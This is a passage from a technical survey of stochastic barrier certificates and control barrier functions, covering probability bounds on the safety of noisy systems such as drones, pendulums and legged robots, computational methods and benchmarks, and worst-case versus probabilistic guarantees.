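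The function B = |x| is a supermartingale because A averages 0.8, and it proves that the probability of the state ever becoming unsafe is at most 20%. A higher power of |x| can give a tighter bound. The average of A³ is about 0.9, so |x|³ is also a supermartingale, and the bound falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. The fourth power fails because A⁴ averages about 1.05. Kushner observes that the fastest-growing function that still meets the condition gives, in a sense, the best bound. His early report applies the same idea to continuous time, using the highest power of V whose expected value does not increase.

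Gusts still move the drone when it is at the middle of its corridor, x = 0. Since x² is lowest there, any movement raises it, so its expected value must rise. Santoyo and colleagues cite Kushner's result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the constant B = 1 satisfies all four conditions with c = 0, although it proves nothing because η = 1.

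The restriction to bounded sets matters, however. Suppose a boat drifts away from a pier by 0.1 m per step on average, while waves add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Let d be its distance from the pier, with d ≤ 0 unsafe. The expected next value of B = exp(−0.8d) equals its current value, so c = 0. If the boat starts 10 m away, the probability that it ever hits the pier is at most exp(−8), or about 0.03%. This probability is small even though the waves never weaken, because the boat moves away from the pier on average.

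### Can a system with unbounded noise be certain to stay safe?

Given unlimited time, the drone becomes unsafe with probability 1. From any safe state, the next offset is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that it lands outside the safe set is smallest when the drone starts the step at x = 0, where it is p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The drone stays safe through each step with probability at most 1 − p, so it stays safe for N steps with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. No certificate with c = 0 can help here, because it would have to prove that the all-time risk is below 1.

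A better controller would not change this conclusion, even with unlimited thrust, because it has to choose its input before the gust arrives. The best it can do is aim for the middle of the corridor at every step.

In practice, "eventually" may be a very long time. At ten steps per second, a year has about 320 million steps, and the exponential certificate limits the chance that the system becomes unsafe during that year to less than one in 50,000.

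The argument depends on time passing in steps. In continuous time, a common model of noise is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path W whose change over a time t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t. Because the path has no jumps, a controller that reacts instantly can push the state back before it reaches the boundary, so certainty about safety is at least conceivable.

### Two claims of safety with probability 1

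Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, claimed such certainty for two kinds of control barrier function. He considered systems of the form

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW,

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The *drift* of a function h is the rate at which its expected value changes. In one dimension it is

h′(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ½σ(x)²·h″(x).

The second term does not appear in the deterministic case. Noise pushes the state up and down equally often, but if h curves upwards, as x² does, the resulting increases in h outweigh the decreases.

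The first kind is the *zero* control barrier function, whose drift must be at least −h wherever h is positive. This is the safety-filter condition dh/dt ≥ −a·h, with a = 1 and the drift in place of the derivative. The second is the *reciprocal* control barrier function, the older form that becomes infinite at the boundary, like 1/h. Its drift must be at most α₃(h), where α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. Clark stated that if a controller always satisfies either condition, the system stays safe for all time with probability 1.

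The claim that zero control barrier functions keep a random system safe with probability 1 is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves it with Brownian motion, dx = dW, where the safe states are x ≥ 0 and h = x. The drift of h is 0, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But starting from x = 1, the system falls below 0 within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

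This correction, which Clark co-authored, also locates the mistake in his proof. The proof picks a level of h, divides time at the moments when the path crosses it, and shows by induction that an inequality holds on each interval in turn. This covers all time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But a Brownian path crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first touching it, so all the crossing times in the proof coincide and the induction covers no time after that first touch.

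The error had consequences, as So and colleagues list five later papers that used the false guarantee.

The zero condition still proves something over a finite time. Suppose h is never larger than H. Then B = 1 − h/H is at least 1 on the unsafe states, its drift is at most 1 − B, and one of the bounds in the paper by Santoyo and colleagues shows that the system stays safe up to time T with probability at least

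(h(x₀)/H)·exp(−T).

If h starts at half its maximum, this lower bound is 18% for T = 1 and 0.3% for T = 5, both far from certainty.

### Why the reciprocal claim survives

Clark's proof for reciprocal functions uses the same induction. Because So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample to the theorem, they proved the theorem another way, for systems that start strictly inside the safe set.

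When h has an upper limit, the bound η + cN suggests a short proof. Let b be an upper limit on the drift of the reciprocal function B, and let B₀ be its starting value. For any large number K, the function B/K starts at B₀/K and has a drift of at most b/K. In continuous time the bound has the same form, with time in place of the number of steps. So the chance that B reaches K before time t is at most

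(B₀ + bt)/K.

B must exceed every value of K before the state can reach the boundary. The chance of reaching the boundary before time t is therefore at most this fraction for every K, however large, so it is 0.

If h has no upper bound, the drift of B may be large far from the boundary, where α₃(h) is large. For this case, So and colleagues use *local time*, which measures how much time a random path spends at a given level. It lets them bound the effect of everything that happens while B is below its starting value.

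### The price of certainty

To see what a reciprocal function demands, take dx = u dt + dW, again with x ≥ 0 as the safe set, so that the controller can push the state away from 0. With B = 1/x and α₃(h) = h, the condition on the input becomes

u ≥ 1/x − x³.

At x = 1 the controller need not push at all. At x = 0.1 it has to push with a strength of about 10, and at x = 0.01 with a strength of 100. No real motor can supply the strength required as x approaches 0. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) also notes that the inputs have to be unbounded at the safety boundary.

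An unlimited input is necessary here but not sufficient. So and colleagues consider pushes of strength γ/xᵖ. If p is below 1, the state reaches 0 with positive probability, so even a push of 1/√x, which has no upper limit, does not guarantee safety. If p = 1, the state never reaches 0 as long as γ is at least ½. If p is above 1, any positive γ is enough. Near the boundary, the function B = 1/x requires a push of 1/x, twice what is necessary. Choosing B = 1/√x lowers that requirement to 0.75/x.

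If the input is limited, the controller can no longer guarantee safety with certainty. Suppose u can be at most 1 and the state starts at x = 1. Even if the controller pushes away from 0 at full strength forever, the state reaches 0 at some point with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. On a bounded safe set, such as |x| ≤ 1, the state cannot keep moving away from the boundary, and with limited input it eventually leaves the set with probability 1. The reason is the same as for the drone, with a unit of time in place of a step.

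A computer that holds its input constant between samples cannot guarantee safety on a bounded set either, however powerful its motors, because the noise has some chance of carrying the state out before the computer can react. The surviving theorem is correct, but it assumes a controller that reacts instantly and without limit, which no machine has. For real machines, a probability bound over a stated horizon seems more useful. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) treats the two aims separately, giving conditions for safety with probability 1 and a different version of the zero function for evaluating the probability of staying in the safe set.

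### Safe at each step, unsafe in the long run

Many controllers for random systems enforce a condition on the next step only, for instance that the next state is safe with probability at least 99.9999%. These risks add up over time, as they did for the cart with a 0.1% chance of a crash at each step. At 100 steps per second, a system that takes the full permitted risk at every step has about a one in 5,600 chance of staying safe for a full day.

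A designer who wants at most a 1% risk of failure over a billion steps can require a risk of at most 10⁻¹¹ at each step, because the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For a guarantee over all time, even a tiny constant risk is too much, so the risk per step has to fall quickly enough for its sum to stay finite, as it does for the boat that drifts away from the pier.

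The probability of being safe at a particular moment can also be mistaken for the probability of staying safe over a long run. If the gusts on the drone had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the drone would be in the safe set at any given late step with probability 99.6%. But from every safe state it would leave on the next step with probability at least 0.086%, so its chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps would be below one in 5,000. Both figures hold because the drone occasionally leaves the safe set and soon returns. Kushner calls this *recurrence* and treats it as a form of stability. Recurrence may be good enough for a room that is briefly too warm, but a drone cannot return to the safe set after hitting a wall.

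An expected value can also hide unsafe paths. In the counterexample to Clark's theorem, the expected value of x stays at 1, although 92% of the paths have gone below 0 by time 100. The paths that moved far upwards offset the ones that crossed. A condition on the expected value of h, such as the one for zero functions, does not distinguish between these two kinds of path. The stochastic certificate avoids this problem because B is never negative, which limits how much very safe paths can offset unsafe ones.

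A condition on the next step can also be satisfied when failure is already unavoidable. The cart, for example, can be too close to the wall to stop but still be in front of it a tenth of a second later. The function B has to measure the danger that builds up over many steps, as the stopping distance does for the cart.

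## How are probability bounds computed, and how good are they?

To prove a probability bound, a program has to find a function B whose expected next value is at most B + c at every safe state. This expected value is an average over all possible noise values, and it generally has no simple formula. Each method therefore restricts B to a family of functions for which it can calculate or bound the average. The choice of family largely determines how far the proven bound exceeds the true risk.

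### Polynomials and moments

If the dynamics and B are both polynomials, the expected next value of B depends on the noise w only through its *moments*, the average values of w, w², w³ and so on. For Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the odd moments are 0 and the even ones are σ², 3σ⁴, 15σ⁶ and so on. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) also gives the formula for uniform noise.

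Consider again the drone whose sideways offset follows x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts with |x| ≤ 0.2, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. For B = x⁴, the expected next value is

0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003,

which exceeds x⁴ by at most 0.00036. With c = 0.00036 and η = 0.0016, the risk over ten steps is at most 0.5%, compared with 14% for x². The bound from x⁶ is 0.04%.

A sum-of-squares program chooses all the coefficients of B together to minimise η + cN subject to the certificate's conditions. Because the objective includes the horizon N, the best certificate for ten steps may be a poor one for a thousand. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025) compares this approach with one that writes polynomials in Bernstein form. If all the coefficients in that form are nonnegative, the polynomial is nonnegative on a box.

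### When the dynamics are a neural network

The output of a neural network is not a polynomial in its input, so the moments alone do not give the expected value. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, get around this for networks that predict a system's next state, with Gaussian noise added to the prediction. Their method has three steps:

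1. It divides the safe set into cells.
2. In each cell, it computes two linear functions of the state that enclose the network's output from below and above.
3. It replaces the output with a new variable y and searches for a polynomial B whose expected value at y + w is at most B(x) + c, for every x in the cell and every y between the two linear functions.

The third step no longer involves the network, and the expected value is again a polynomial, now in y. A version that needs less computation bounds the output between two constants instead of two linear functions. Suppose the output is exactly 0.5x on the cell where x runs from 0 to 0.2. The linear functions can match it exactly, but the constants are 0 and 0.1, so the proof also has to cover combinations that never occur, such as x = 0 with y = 0.1.

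The table gives the probability of safety proven with each kind of enclosure. For each network listed, the results are for the finest division into cells that Mazouz and colleagues tried. The Husky is a wheeled robot that has to stay in its lane, and the acrobot is a two-link pendulum.

| Model | Variables | Layers × neurons | Cells | Constants | Linear functions | Minutes (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
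| Pendulum | 2 | 2 × 64 | 480 | 0.802 | 0.919 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 | 6.3 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 | 225 |
| Husky | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 401 |
| Husky | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0 | 0.088 | 26 |

Mazouz and colleagues write that they obtained nontrivial bounds in all the case studies, but the bound for the five-variable Husky was 0 for every number of cells they tried. The other results are also weaker than they look, because the listed values of c match the reported probabilities only for a horizon of one step. For the two-layer pendulum model, c is 0.079, so the bound would fall to zero by the thirteenth step.

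When a bound is below 95%, the method adds a correction to the input in the cells where B can rise too much on average. With linear enclosures, this raised the bound to at least 95% in all but two cases and cut c to 10⁻⁶. At that value, a bound of 95.1% falls by only 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps. Loose enclosures make the correction more intrusive. For the two-layer pendulum, it acted in every cell of a 120-cell partition but in only 24% of the cells of a 480-cell partition.

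### Constants on cells

A *piecewise-constant* certificate takes a single value on each cell of the safe set and equals 1 outside it. To get its expected next value, the program multiplies each cell's value by the probability of landing there, adds the results, and adds the probability of landing outside the safe set. These probabilities depend on where the state is within its current cell, so the program first computes a lower and an upper limit on each.

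Even two cells can give a useful bound. Suppose the drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 0.2. The function x² then bounds the ten-step risk at 44%. Let the inner cell be |x| ≤ 0.5 and the outer cell be the rest of the safe set.

- From the inner cell, the drone lands in the outer cell with probability at most 10.6% and outside the safe set with probability at most 0.009%.
- From the outer cell, it lands in the inner cell with probability at least 50% and outside the safe set with probability at most 0.62%.

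If B is 0 on the inner cell and 0.01 on the outer one, the condition holds in both cells with c = 0.00115. The drone starts in the inner cell, so η = 0 and the risk over ten steps is at most 1.15%.

With more cells, a program has to choose all the values at once, and the condition must hold for every combination of probabilities within the limits. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) turns this into a linear program, which is much easier to solve than a semidefinite program of similar size. Its second method is counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one linear program proposes values and another checks them. A third method uses gradient descent, which needs less memory and returns a valid certificate, though not necessarily the best one.

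### What dynamic programming would give

*Dynamic programming* calculates the exact risk by working backwards from the last step. Let vₖ(x) be the probability that a system at state x at step k is unsafe then or becomes unsafe by step N. At step N, this probability is 1 on the unsafe states and 0 on the safe ones. At each earlier step k, vₖ is still 1 on the unsafe states, and on each safe state it equals the expected value of vₖ₊₁ at the next state. The last function calculated, v₀, gives the exact risk from every starting state. For most systems, however, nobody can write these functions down exactly.

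Chen and colleagues show that a certificate is an upper limit on them. At every step,

vₖ(x) ≤ B(x) + c(N − k).

The bound holds at step N because B is at least 0 on safe states and at least 1 on unsafe ones. If it holds at step k + 1, it also holds at step k. On a safe state, the expected next value of B is at most B + c, which accounts for the additional c in the bound at step k. On an unsafe state, the true probability is 1 and B is at least 1.

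The formula also shows where a certificate loses accuracy. The same c must hold at every safe state, including states the system rarely visits. The same B is used for all N steps, although the true risk depends on how many steps remain. At unsafe states, B can be far above 1, although the true risk there is exactly 1.

One of Chen and colleagues' test systems shows how much this last point can matter. At each step, the state x is multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 0.5. It starts at −0.9 and is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. The exact risk over 50 steps is 23.2%. The expected next value of x⁴ is 0.7625x⁴, so x⁴ is a certificate with c = 0, but its bound is 66%. On the first step, the system becomes unsafe with probability 19%, landing as far out as 1.35, where x⁴ is 3.3. These unsafe jumps account for 0.39 of the expected value of x⁴ after that step, twice their probability.

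It would be natural to use the fact that x⁴ shrinks by a quarter per step on average. Suppose that the expected next value of B is at most λB + c. The same backward argument then suggests a risk of at most

λᴺη + c(1 + λ + … + λᴺ⁻¹).

With λ = 0.7625 and c = 0, the formula gives a limit of less than one in a million, which is false. The argument fails at unsafe states, where the claimed limit shrinks at every step while the true risk stays at 1. Earlier papers prevent this by requiring λ + c ≥ 1. Chen and colleagues weaken this requirement, asking only that the formula give at least 1 when the value of B at any unsafe state replaces η. Checking this for the full horizon is enough, because the limit at each unsafe state either only rises or only falls as the number of steps grows.

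On this test system, the weaker requirement gave tighter bounds than the standard certificate for every tested λ up to 1. On the other example, a random walk with Gaussian steps, the bounds were the same as before. The user also has to choose λ before each search. Chen and colleagues point out that similar conditions could give a lower limit on the risk, and the gap between the two limits would show how loose they can be.

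### Dynamic programming on a finite grid

To run dynamic programming on a computer, engineers group the states into cells, as for a piecewise-constant certificate. The cells and the limits on the probabilities of moving between them form an *interval Markov chain*. At each backward step, the program assumes the worst probabilities within the limits, assigning as much probability as possible to the most dangerous cells. This again gives a proven upper limit on the risk.

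For the drone with two cells, ten backward steps give a bound of 0.97%, compared with 1.15% from the certificate on the same cells. The true risk is below 0.014%, so nearly all the looseness comes from the coarse cells. The program must treat a drone in the inner cell as if it were always at the cell's edge, although the drone usually drifts back towards the middle.

Smaller cells reduce this error, and for continuous dynamics with well-behaved noise the result approaches the true risk as the cells shrink. The certificate bound η + cN can stay well above the true risk however B is chosen. For example, a system with a 1% risk of failure at every step has a 63% risk over 100 steps, but η + cN is at least 100%. The gap hardly matters when the total risk is small.

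Smaller cells mean more of them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids in Lipschitz methods. Here the program also needs limits for every pair of cells. With 20 divisions per axis, that means 160,000 pairs for two variables and 25.6 billion for four, although a program can skip pairs with negligible probability. A piecewise-constant certificate needs the same limits, so it avoids only the repeated backward steps. A polynomial certificate for polynomial dynamics needs no cells, so it is more practical when there are many variables.

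### Benchmarks

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Laurenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that computes both polynomial and piecewise-constant certificates for systems with additive Gaussian noise. The table shows some of the results for a horizon of ten steps. Each probability in it is a proven lower bound on the chance that the system stays safe.

| System | Variables | Method | Probability | Seconds |
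|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, x⁺ = 0.5x + w | 2 | Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Contraction | 2 | Polynomial, degree 30 | 0.90 | 2,163 |
| Contraction | 2 | 64 cells, linear program | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Neural pendulum | 2 | Polynomial, degree 2 (480 cells) | 0.94 | 118 |
| Neural pendulum | 2 | 480 cells, linear program | 0.97 | 209 |
| Neural pendulum | 2 | 480 cells, gradient descent | 0.96 | 19 |
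| Two water tanks | 2 | Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Two water tanks | 2 | Polynomial, degree 8 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | Polynomial, degree 4 (1,250 cells) | 0.00 | 1,819 |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 1,250 cells, linear program | 0.65 | 1,608 |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 1,250 cells, gradient descent | 0.64 | 15 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Polynomial, degree 4 | 1.00 | 3.4 |

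The contraction is a two-dimensional version of the drone, with a safe set that reaches from −1 to 0.5 on each axis. Its true risk is at most about 0.014%. Even at degree 30, the polynomial certificate takes 36 minutes to compute and only bounds the risk at 10%. The piecewise-constant certificate gives a bound of about 1% in under a second, but that is still about 70 times too high. The polynomial probably does worse because it cannot stay nearly flat across the safe set and then level off at 1 outside it.

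Mazouz and colleagues write that piecewise-constant certificates consistently outperform polynomial ones, but their detailed results are more mixed. For the pendulum with 120 cells, the polynomial certificate gave a better bound (0.93) than the piecewise-constant one (0.88). If the reported times cover only the optimisation, they also understate how long the piecewise-constant method takes, because it first has to compute the transition probabilities, a step that *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* times separately. For the unicycle, going from 1,250 to 1,800 cells did not improve the bound. But in four dimensions, 44% more cells makes each cell only about 9% narrower, so this is little evidence of what a much finer grid would achieve.

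They also compare their polynomial method with two older tools and describe it as up to four orders of magnitude faster than its closest competitor, PRoTECT. In the runs where it and PRoTECT both found a certificate with a useful bound, it was at most about 370 times faster.

The bounds for three other benchmarks are doubtful. The toolbox reports a probability of 1.00 for each, but as the paper describes them, all three systems become unsafe within ten steps even without noise. The first is an oscillator whose two variables must stay between −6 and 6, but the printed equations take one of its initial states, (5, 5), to (5.5, −7.5) in a single step. The second is a set of three unheated rooms that must stay above 17 °C, but with surroundings at 10 °C, they cool from 19 °C to about 16 °C. The third is a thermostat whose room drops from 20 °C to about 1 °C in one step. The thermostat's equations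 probably contain a misprint, because changing one coefficient from 0.6 to 0.06 keeps the room near 20 °C. For the oscillator and the rooms, either the description or the certificate must be wrong.

PRoTECT has a similar problem at high degrees. For a slower contraction, x⁺ = 0.95x + w, the values of η and c listed for its degree-24 certificate imply a risk below one in 100,000. The true risk from the worst initial state is at least seven times that, so if the printed values are correct, the certificate is invalid. Rounding errors in the semidefinite solver could cause this. A simple check is to simulate the system from a few initial states and compare the results with the claimed bound.

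### Neural supermartingales

B can also be a neural network. In discrete time, its expected next value has no formula, but a program can bound it by dividing both the states and the noise into cells. The program multiplies the probability of each noise cell by the highest value B could take after noise from that cell, and adds the products. For Gaussian noise, the outermost cells are unbounded, so B needs an upper limit, which the designer can build into the network's last layer.

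In continuous time, this average isn't needed, because the condition is on the drift of B, which a program can calculate from the dynamics and the network's weights. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, use this to prove that a system reaches a target set without becoming unsafe first. Their certificate V is nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial states and at least M on the unsafe ones. Its drift must be below a fixed negative number at every state outside the target where V is at most M. The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/M, so a 95% guarantee needs M = 20.

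As with other neural certificates, the training penalises violations of these conditions at random states. At regular intervals, the program verifies the result:

1. It divides the state space into boxes and uses bound propagation to enclose V on each box.
2. From these limits, it computes the probability that V would prove and continues training if this is too low.
3. It computes an upper limit on the drift in each relevant box.
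4. It splits every box where this limit is not negative and tries again, up to a maximum number of splits.

The drift contains second derivatives and squared terms, so the limits on it are much looser than those on V, and most of the splitting happens in the last step. To allow for this, training uses a higher target for M than the guarantee requires. It also penalises large weights, which makes the network easier to bound.

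Neustroev and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two variables each. For an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, each verification took 15 seconds on average, and training needed about three verifications. For a pair of linked random processes whose noise grows with the state, each verification took 21 seconds, and training needed about eleven.

They also claim that once the system reaches the target, it stays there forever with at least a chosen probability. This cannot be true of their pendulum. Their theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the rest point, but the pendulum's noise is equally strong everywhere, so the pendulum, like the drone, eventually leaves any bounded target with probability 1. The condition on V only limits the chance that the pendulum leaves before V returns to a low level, and each new excursion brings another chance of leaving. The bound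 on reaching the target safely does not depend on this claim.

### Estimating the expected value from data

All these methods require the dynamics and the noise distribution to be known. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, presented in 2026) describes a tool that needs only recorded pairs of a state and the next state. The tool estimates the expected value of B one step after a state x as a weighted sum of the values of B at the recorded next states. The weights come from kernel regression, so pairs that started near x usually count most.

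The tool writes B as a sum of a few sine and cosine waves with unknown coefficients. The estimated expected value is linear in those coefficients, so each condition becomes a linear inequality at any given state. The tool imposes these inequalities on a grid of states, which makes the search for B a linear program. B has no high-frequency waves, so it cannot change much between grid points, and a small margin in the inequalities is enough to make the conditions hold there too.

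The simplest test uses the drone's equation again, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and states with |x| ≥ 0.9 are unsafe. LUCID took one second to prove a safety probability of 93.07% over 15 steps. For the same sets, an exponential certificate like the one used earlier for the drone limits the risk to about one in 20 million instead of 7%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the exponential certificate uses the exact equation and the shape of the noise. But it shows that a system with a reported safety probability of 93% can in fact almost never fail.

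The other tests covered only five steps. The proven bounds on the probability of staying safe were 63% and 52% for two nonlinear systems with two variables, and 54% for a car with a neural controller overtaking another car, which took 94 minutes to compute. In simulations from selected starting states, the systems stayed safe in about 95–100% of runs. The bounds cover every starting state, so part of the gap could come from states that nobody simulated.

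Casablanca and colleagues state that, for the two nonlinear systems, the certificate applies only to the distribution estimated from the data. To cover the real system, it needs an extra margin for the error in that estimate. As with other kernel methods, guaranteeing that the margin is large enough requires an assumption about the unknown system. For the drone's equation, the researchers instead gave the true dynamics to the solver dReal, which confirmed that the certificate was valid.

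## When is a worst-case guarantee better than a probability bound, and when is it worse?

Worst-case and stochastic certificates can cover the same machine, so a designer often has to choose between them. Take the drone again, whose sideways offset in metres follows

x⁺ = 0.5x + e,

with |x| ≤ 1 as the safe set. The term e now stands for everything that 0.5x leaves out, including gusts and mistakes in the model.

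### A limit on the error

Suppose |e| is never more than 0.5. From any safe state, |x⁺| is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the drone stays safe for all time. The proof assumes nothing about the error's distribution, so the error may be random, constant, or chosen at each step by an opponent who can see the drone. The limit cannot be higher, because a constant error of 0.51 takes the drone to 1.02.

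Gaussian gusts have no such limit, but a designer can choose a cut-off and calculate the chance that a gust exceeds it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gust exceeds 0.5 in magnitude with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The worst-case proof covers any ten-step run in which no gust is that large, so the risk over ten steps is at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁶.

This lies between the bounds from the drone's two stochastic certificates, which are 0.14 for x² and 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ for the exponential. The order is the same when gusts are twice as strong, where x² gives 0.44, the cut-off 0.12 and the exponential 0.004.

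The cut-off bound is looser than the exponential one because it counts every gust above 0.5 as a crash, although a gust of 0.5 moves a drone in the middle of its corridor only halfway to the edge. At ten steps per second, the cut-off bound reaches 100% after about two days, while the exponential certificate still bounds the risk below one in 50,000 after a year.

The cut-off needs weaker assumptions, though. It adds up the chance of a large gust at each step, which is valid even if the gusts depend on each other, while the exponential certificate needs each gust to be independent of the past. If the wind instead stays at one random value from the same Gaussian distribution for the whole run, the drone drifts towards twice that value and leaves the safe set within ten steps with probability about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. This probability is well within the cut-off's bound, but more than 600,000 times the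 exponential certificate's bound.

The cut-off is a poor choice if the designer knows only the mean and variance of the gusts. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a gust above 0.5 to 4% per step, or 40% over ten steps. If the gusts are independent, using x² gives a ten-step bound of 14% from the same mean and variance.

### An error that does not average out

Now suppose there is no noise and e is 0.4 at every step, perhaps because of a steady crosswind. The drone settles at 0.8. The worst-case proof covers this, since 0.4 is below 0.5. The proofs behind the stochastic certificates require errors with mean zero, so they do not apply, even though the drone stays safe.

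In a narrower corridor, wrongly assuming that gusts have zero mean makes an unsafe drone appear safe. If states with |x| ≥ 0.7 are unsafe, an exponential certificate based on that assumption limits the risk over ten steps to about 4 in a million. But a drone with a constant error of 0.4 reaches 0.7 within four steps. A designer using a worst-case guarantee would have avoided this mistake, because the proof for this corridor requires |e| ≤ 0.35, and an error of 0.4 exceeds that limit.

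A designer can also combine the two methods. Suppose e is the sum of a push m, which may take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, and a Gaussian gust with a standard deviation of 0.1. The designer then requires the stochastic condition to hold for the worst m. The exponential certificate's ten-step bound rises from less than one in a trillion to about 2 in 100,000, or about 2 in 100 million if the designer also lowers the 30 in its exponent to 25. Allowing even this small bias makes the bound thousands of times weaker, but the bound is still useful and no longer depends on the disturbance having a mean of exactly zero.

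### Safety filters under unbounded noise

A safety filter for a random system can require that the expected value of h at the next step is at least αh, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, used Kushner's inequalities to work out what this condition proves when the noise has no limit. If h is never larger than M and starts at h₀, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

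1 − (h₀/M)·αᴷ.

With α = 0.99 and the best possible start, the bound is 63% after 100 steps. A more detailed version is tighter when the expected value of h is higher than the condition requires. For the drone with h = 1 − x², it gives 13% over ten steps, the same as the refined bound from x².

Many filters check the value of h at the expected next state, rather than the expected value of h at the next state. For h = 1 − x² and noise with standard deviation σ, the expected value of h is lower by σ², because h curves downwards. Cosner and colleagues therefore add a margin to make up for the difference.

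They tested such filters in simulation:

- An inverted pendulum had to stay within 30° of upright. They ran 500 one-second trials from each of many starting states, and the proven risk was higher than the observed one.
- A point mass had to stay inside a unit square while its main controller pushed it towards the right-hand wall. Over 500 trials, a filter that accounted for the noise had fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it. They describe the proven bound as "quite conservative" compared with the simulations.
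- A four-legged robot had to walk along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. They ran 50 trials with each of three controllers. The filter with the margin had the fewest and smallest violations, and the controller without a filter had the largest.

The robot trials are good evidence for adding the margin, but the theorem's assumptions probably do not hold in them. The filter used a model with three state variables, while the simulated robot had 18 degrees of freedom. Cosner and colleagues treated the resulting error as independent random noise and estimated its mean and variance from 15 minutes of walking without a filter. A filter changes how the robot walks, so it may also change the error. The estimated mean was a drift of about 3 mm to one side per time step. They corrected for this drift, but a worst-case limit on the error would also have covered a drift that changed later.

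### A direct comparison with worst-case analysis

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace this bound with one based on Freedman's inequality. It assumes that h never falls more than δ below its expected next value and that the variance of h from one step to the next is at most σ². With λ = αᴷh₀/δ and v = Kσ²/δ², the risk over K steps is at most

(v/(λ + v))^(λ + v)·e^λ.

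Unlike the earlier bound, Freedman's doesn't require an upper limit on h, so h can be the distance to an obstacle. It is also often tighter. Suppose h starts at 5, cannot exceed 10, and does not fall on average (α = 1). The earlier bound limits the probability of failure to 50%, whatever the noise. With δ = 1 and K = 100, Freedman's limits it to 0.3% for σ = 0.1, 10% for σ = 0.2 and 31% for σ = 0.3.

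The limit δ also allows a worst-case analysis, which Cosner and colleagues compare with their probability bound for the system x⁺ = 0.99x + d, where d has mean zero and |d| ≤ 1. They take h = x and ask how far below zero x can fall. In the worst case, d is −1 at every step, so x approaches −100 but never falls below it. They simulated three distributions of d, including a uniform one, and conclude that their probability bounds are much less conservative than the worst-case ones.

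That depends on the horizon. The table applies their formula to a start at x = 0 with a variance of 1/3. (The paper gives 1/3 as the limit on σ, but this must be the variance, because the uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.58.)

| Steps | Lowest possible x | Bound on the chance that x falls below −60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −63 | 0.0009% |
| 200 | −87 | 18% |
| 400 | −98 | 97% |

After 100 steps, the probability bound is clearly more informative than the worst-case limit. After 400 steps, it rules out almost nothing that the worst-case limit allows. The true risk barely changes, since the standard deviation of x never exceeds 4.1 and −60 is almost 15 standard deviations away. The bound weakens because its formula multiplies the distance to the limit by 0.99 for every step in the horizon. The paper's combined bound is zero wherever the worst-case analysis already rules out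 a violation, so it is never worse than worst-case analysis alone.

Cosner and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulated trials of a two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle under random disturbances of limited size. The worst-case analysis gives only the earliest time at which the robot could hit the obstacle. The probability bound increases gradually with the size of the disturbances, so a designer can choose a wider detour to lower the risk.

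The cut-off argument also works for Gaussian noise, which has no limit δ. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) let the designer choose any δ and add to the bound K times the chance that h falls by more than δ in one step. A cut-off can help even when a hard limit exists. Their barrier function is a neural network with outputs between −1 and 1, so δ = 2 is always valid. If h starts close to 1, does not fall on average, and has σ = 0.05, the bound over 100 steps is 48% with δ = 2 and 21% with a cut-off at 0.25, including the extra term for Gaussian noise.

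In their method, a program learns both the dynamics and the barrier function while the system runs, so the bound also needs a limit on the learned model's error.

### Learned models with bounded noise

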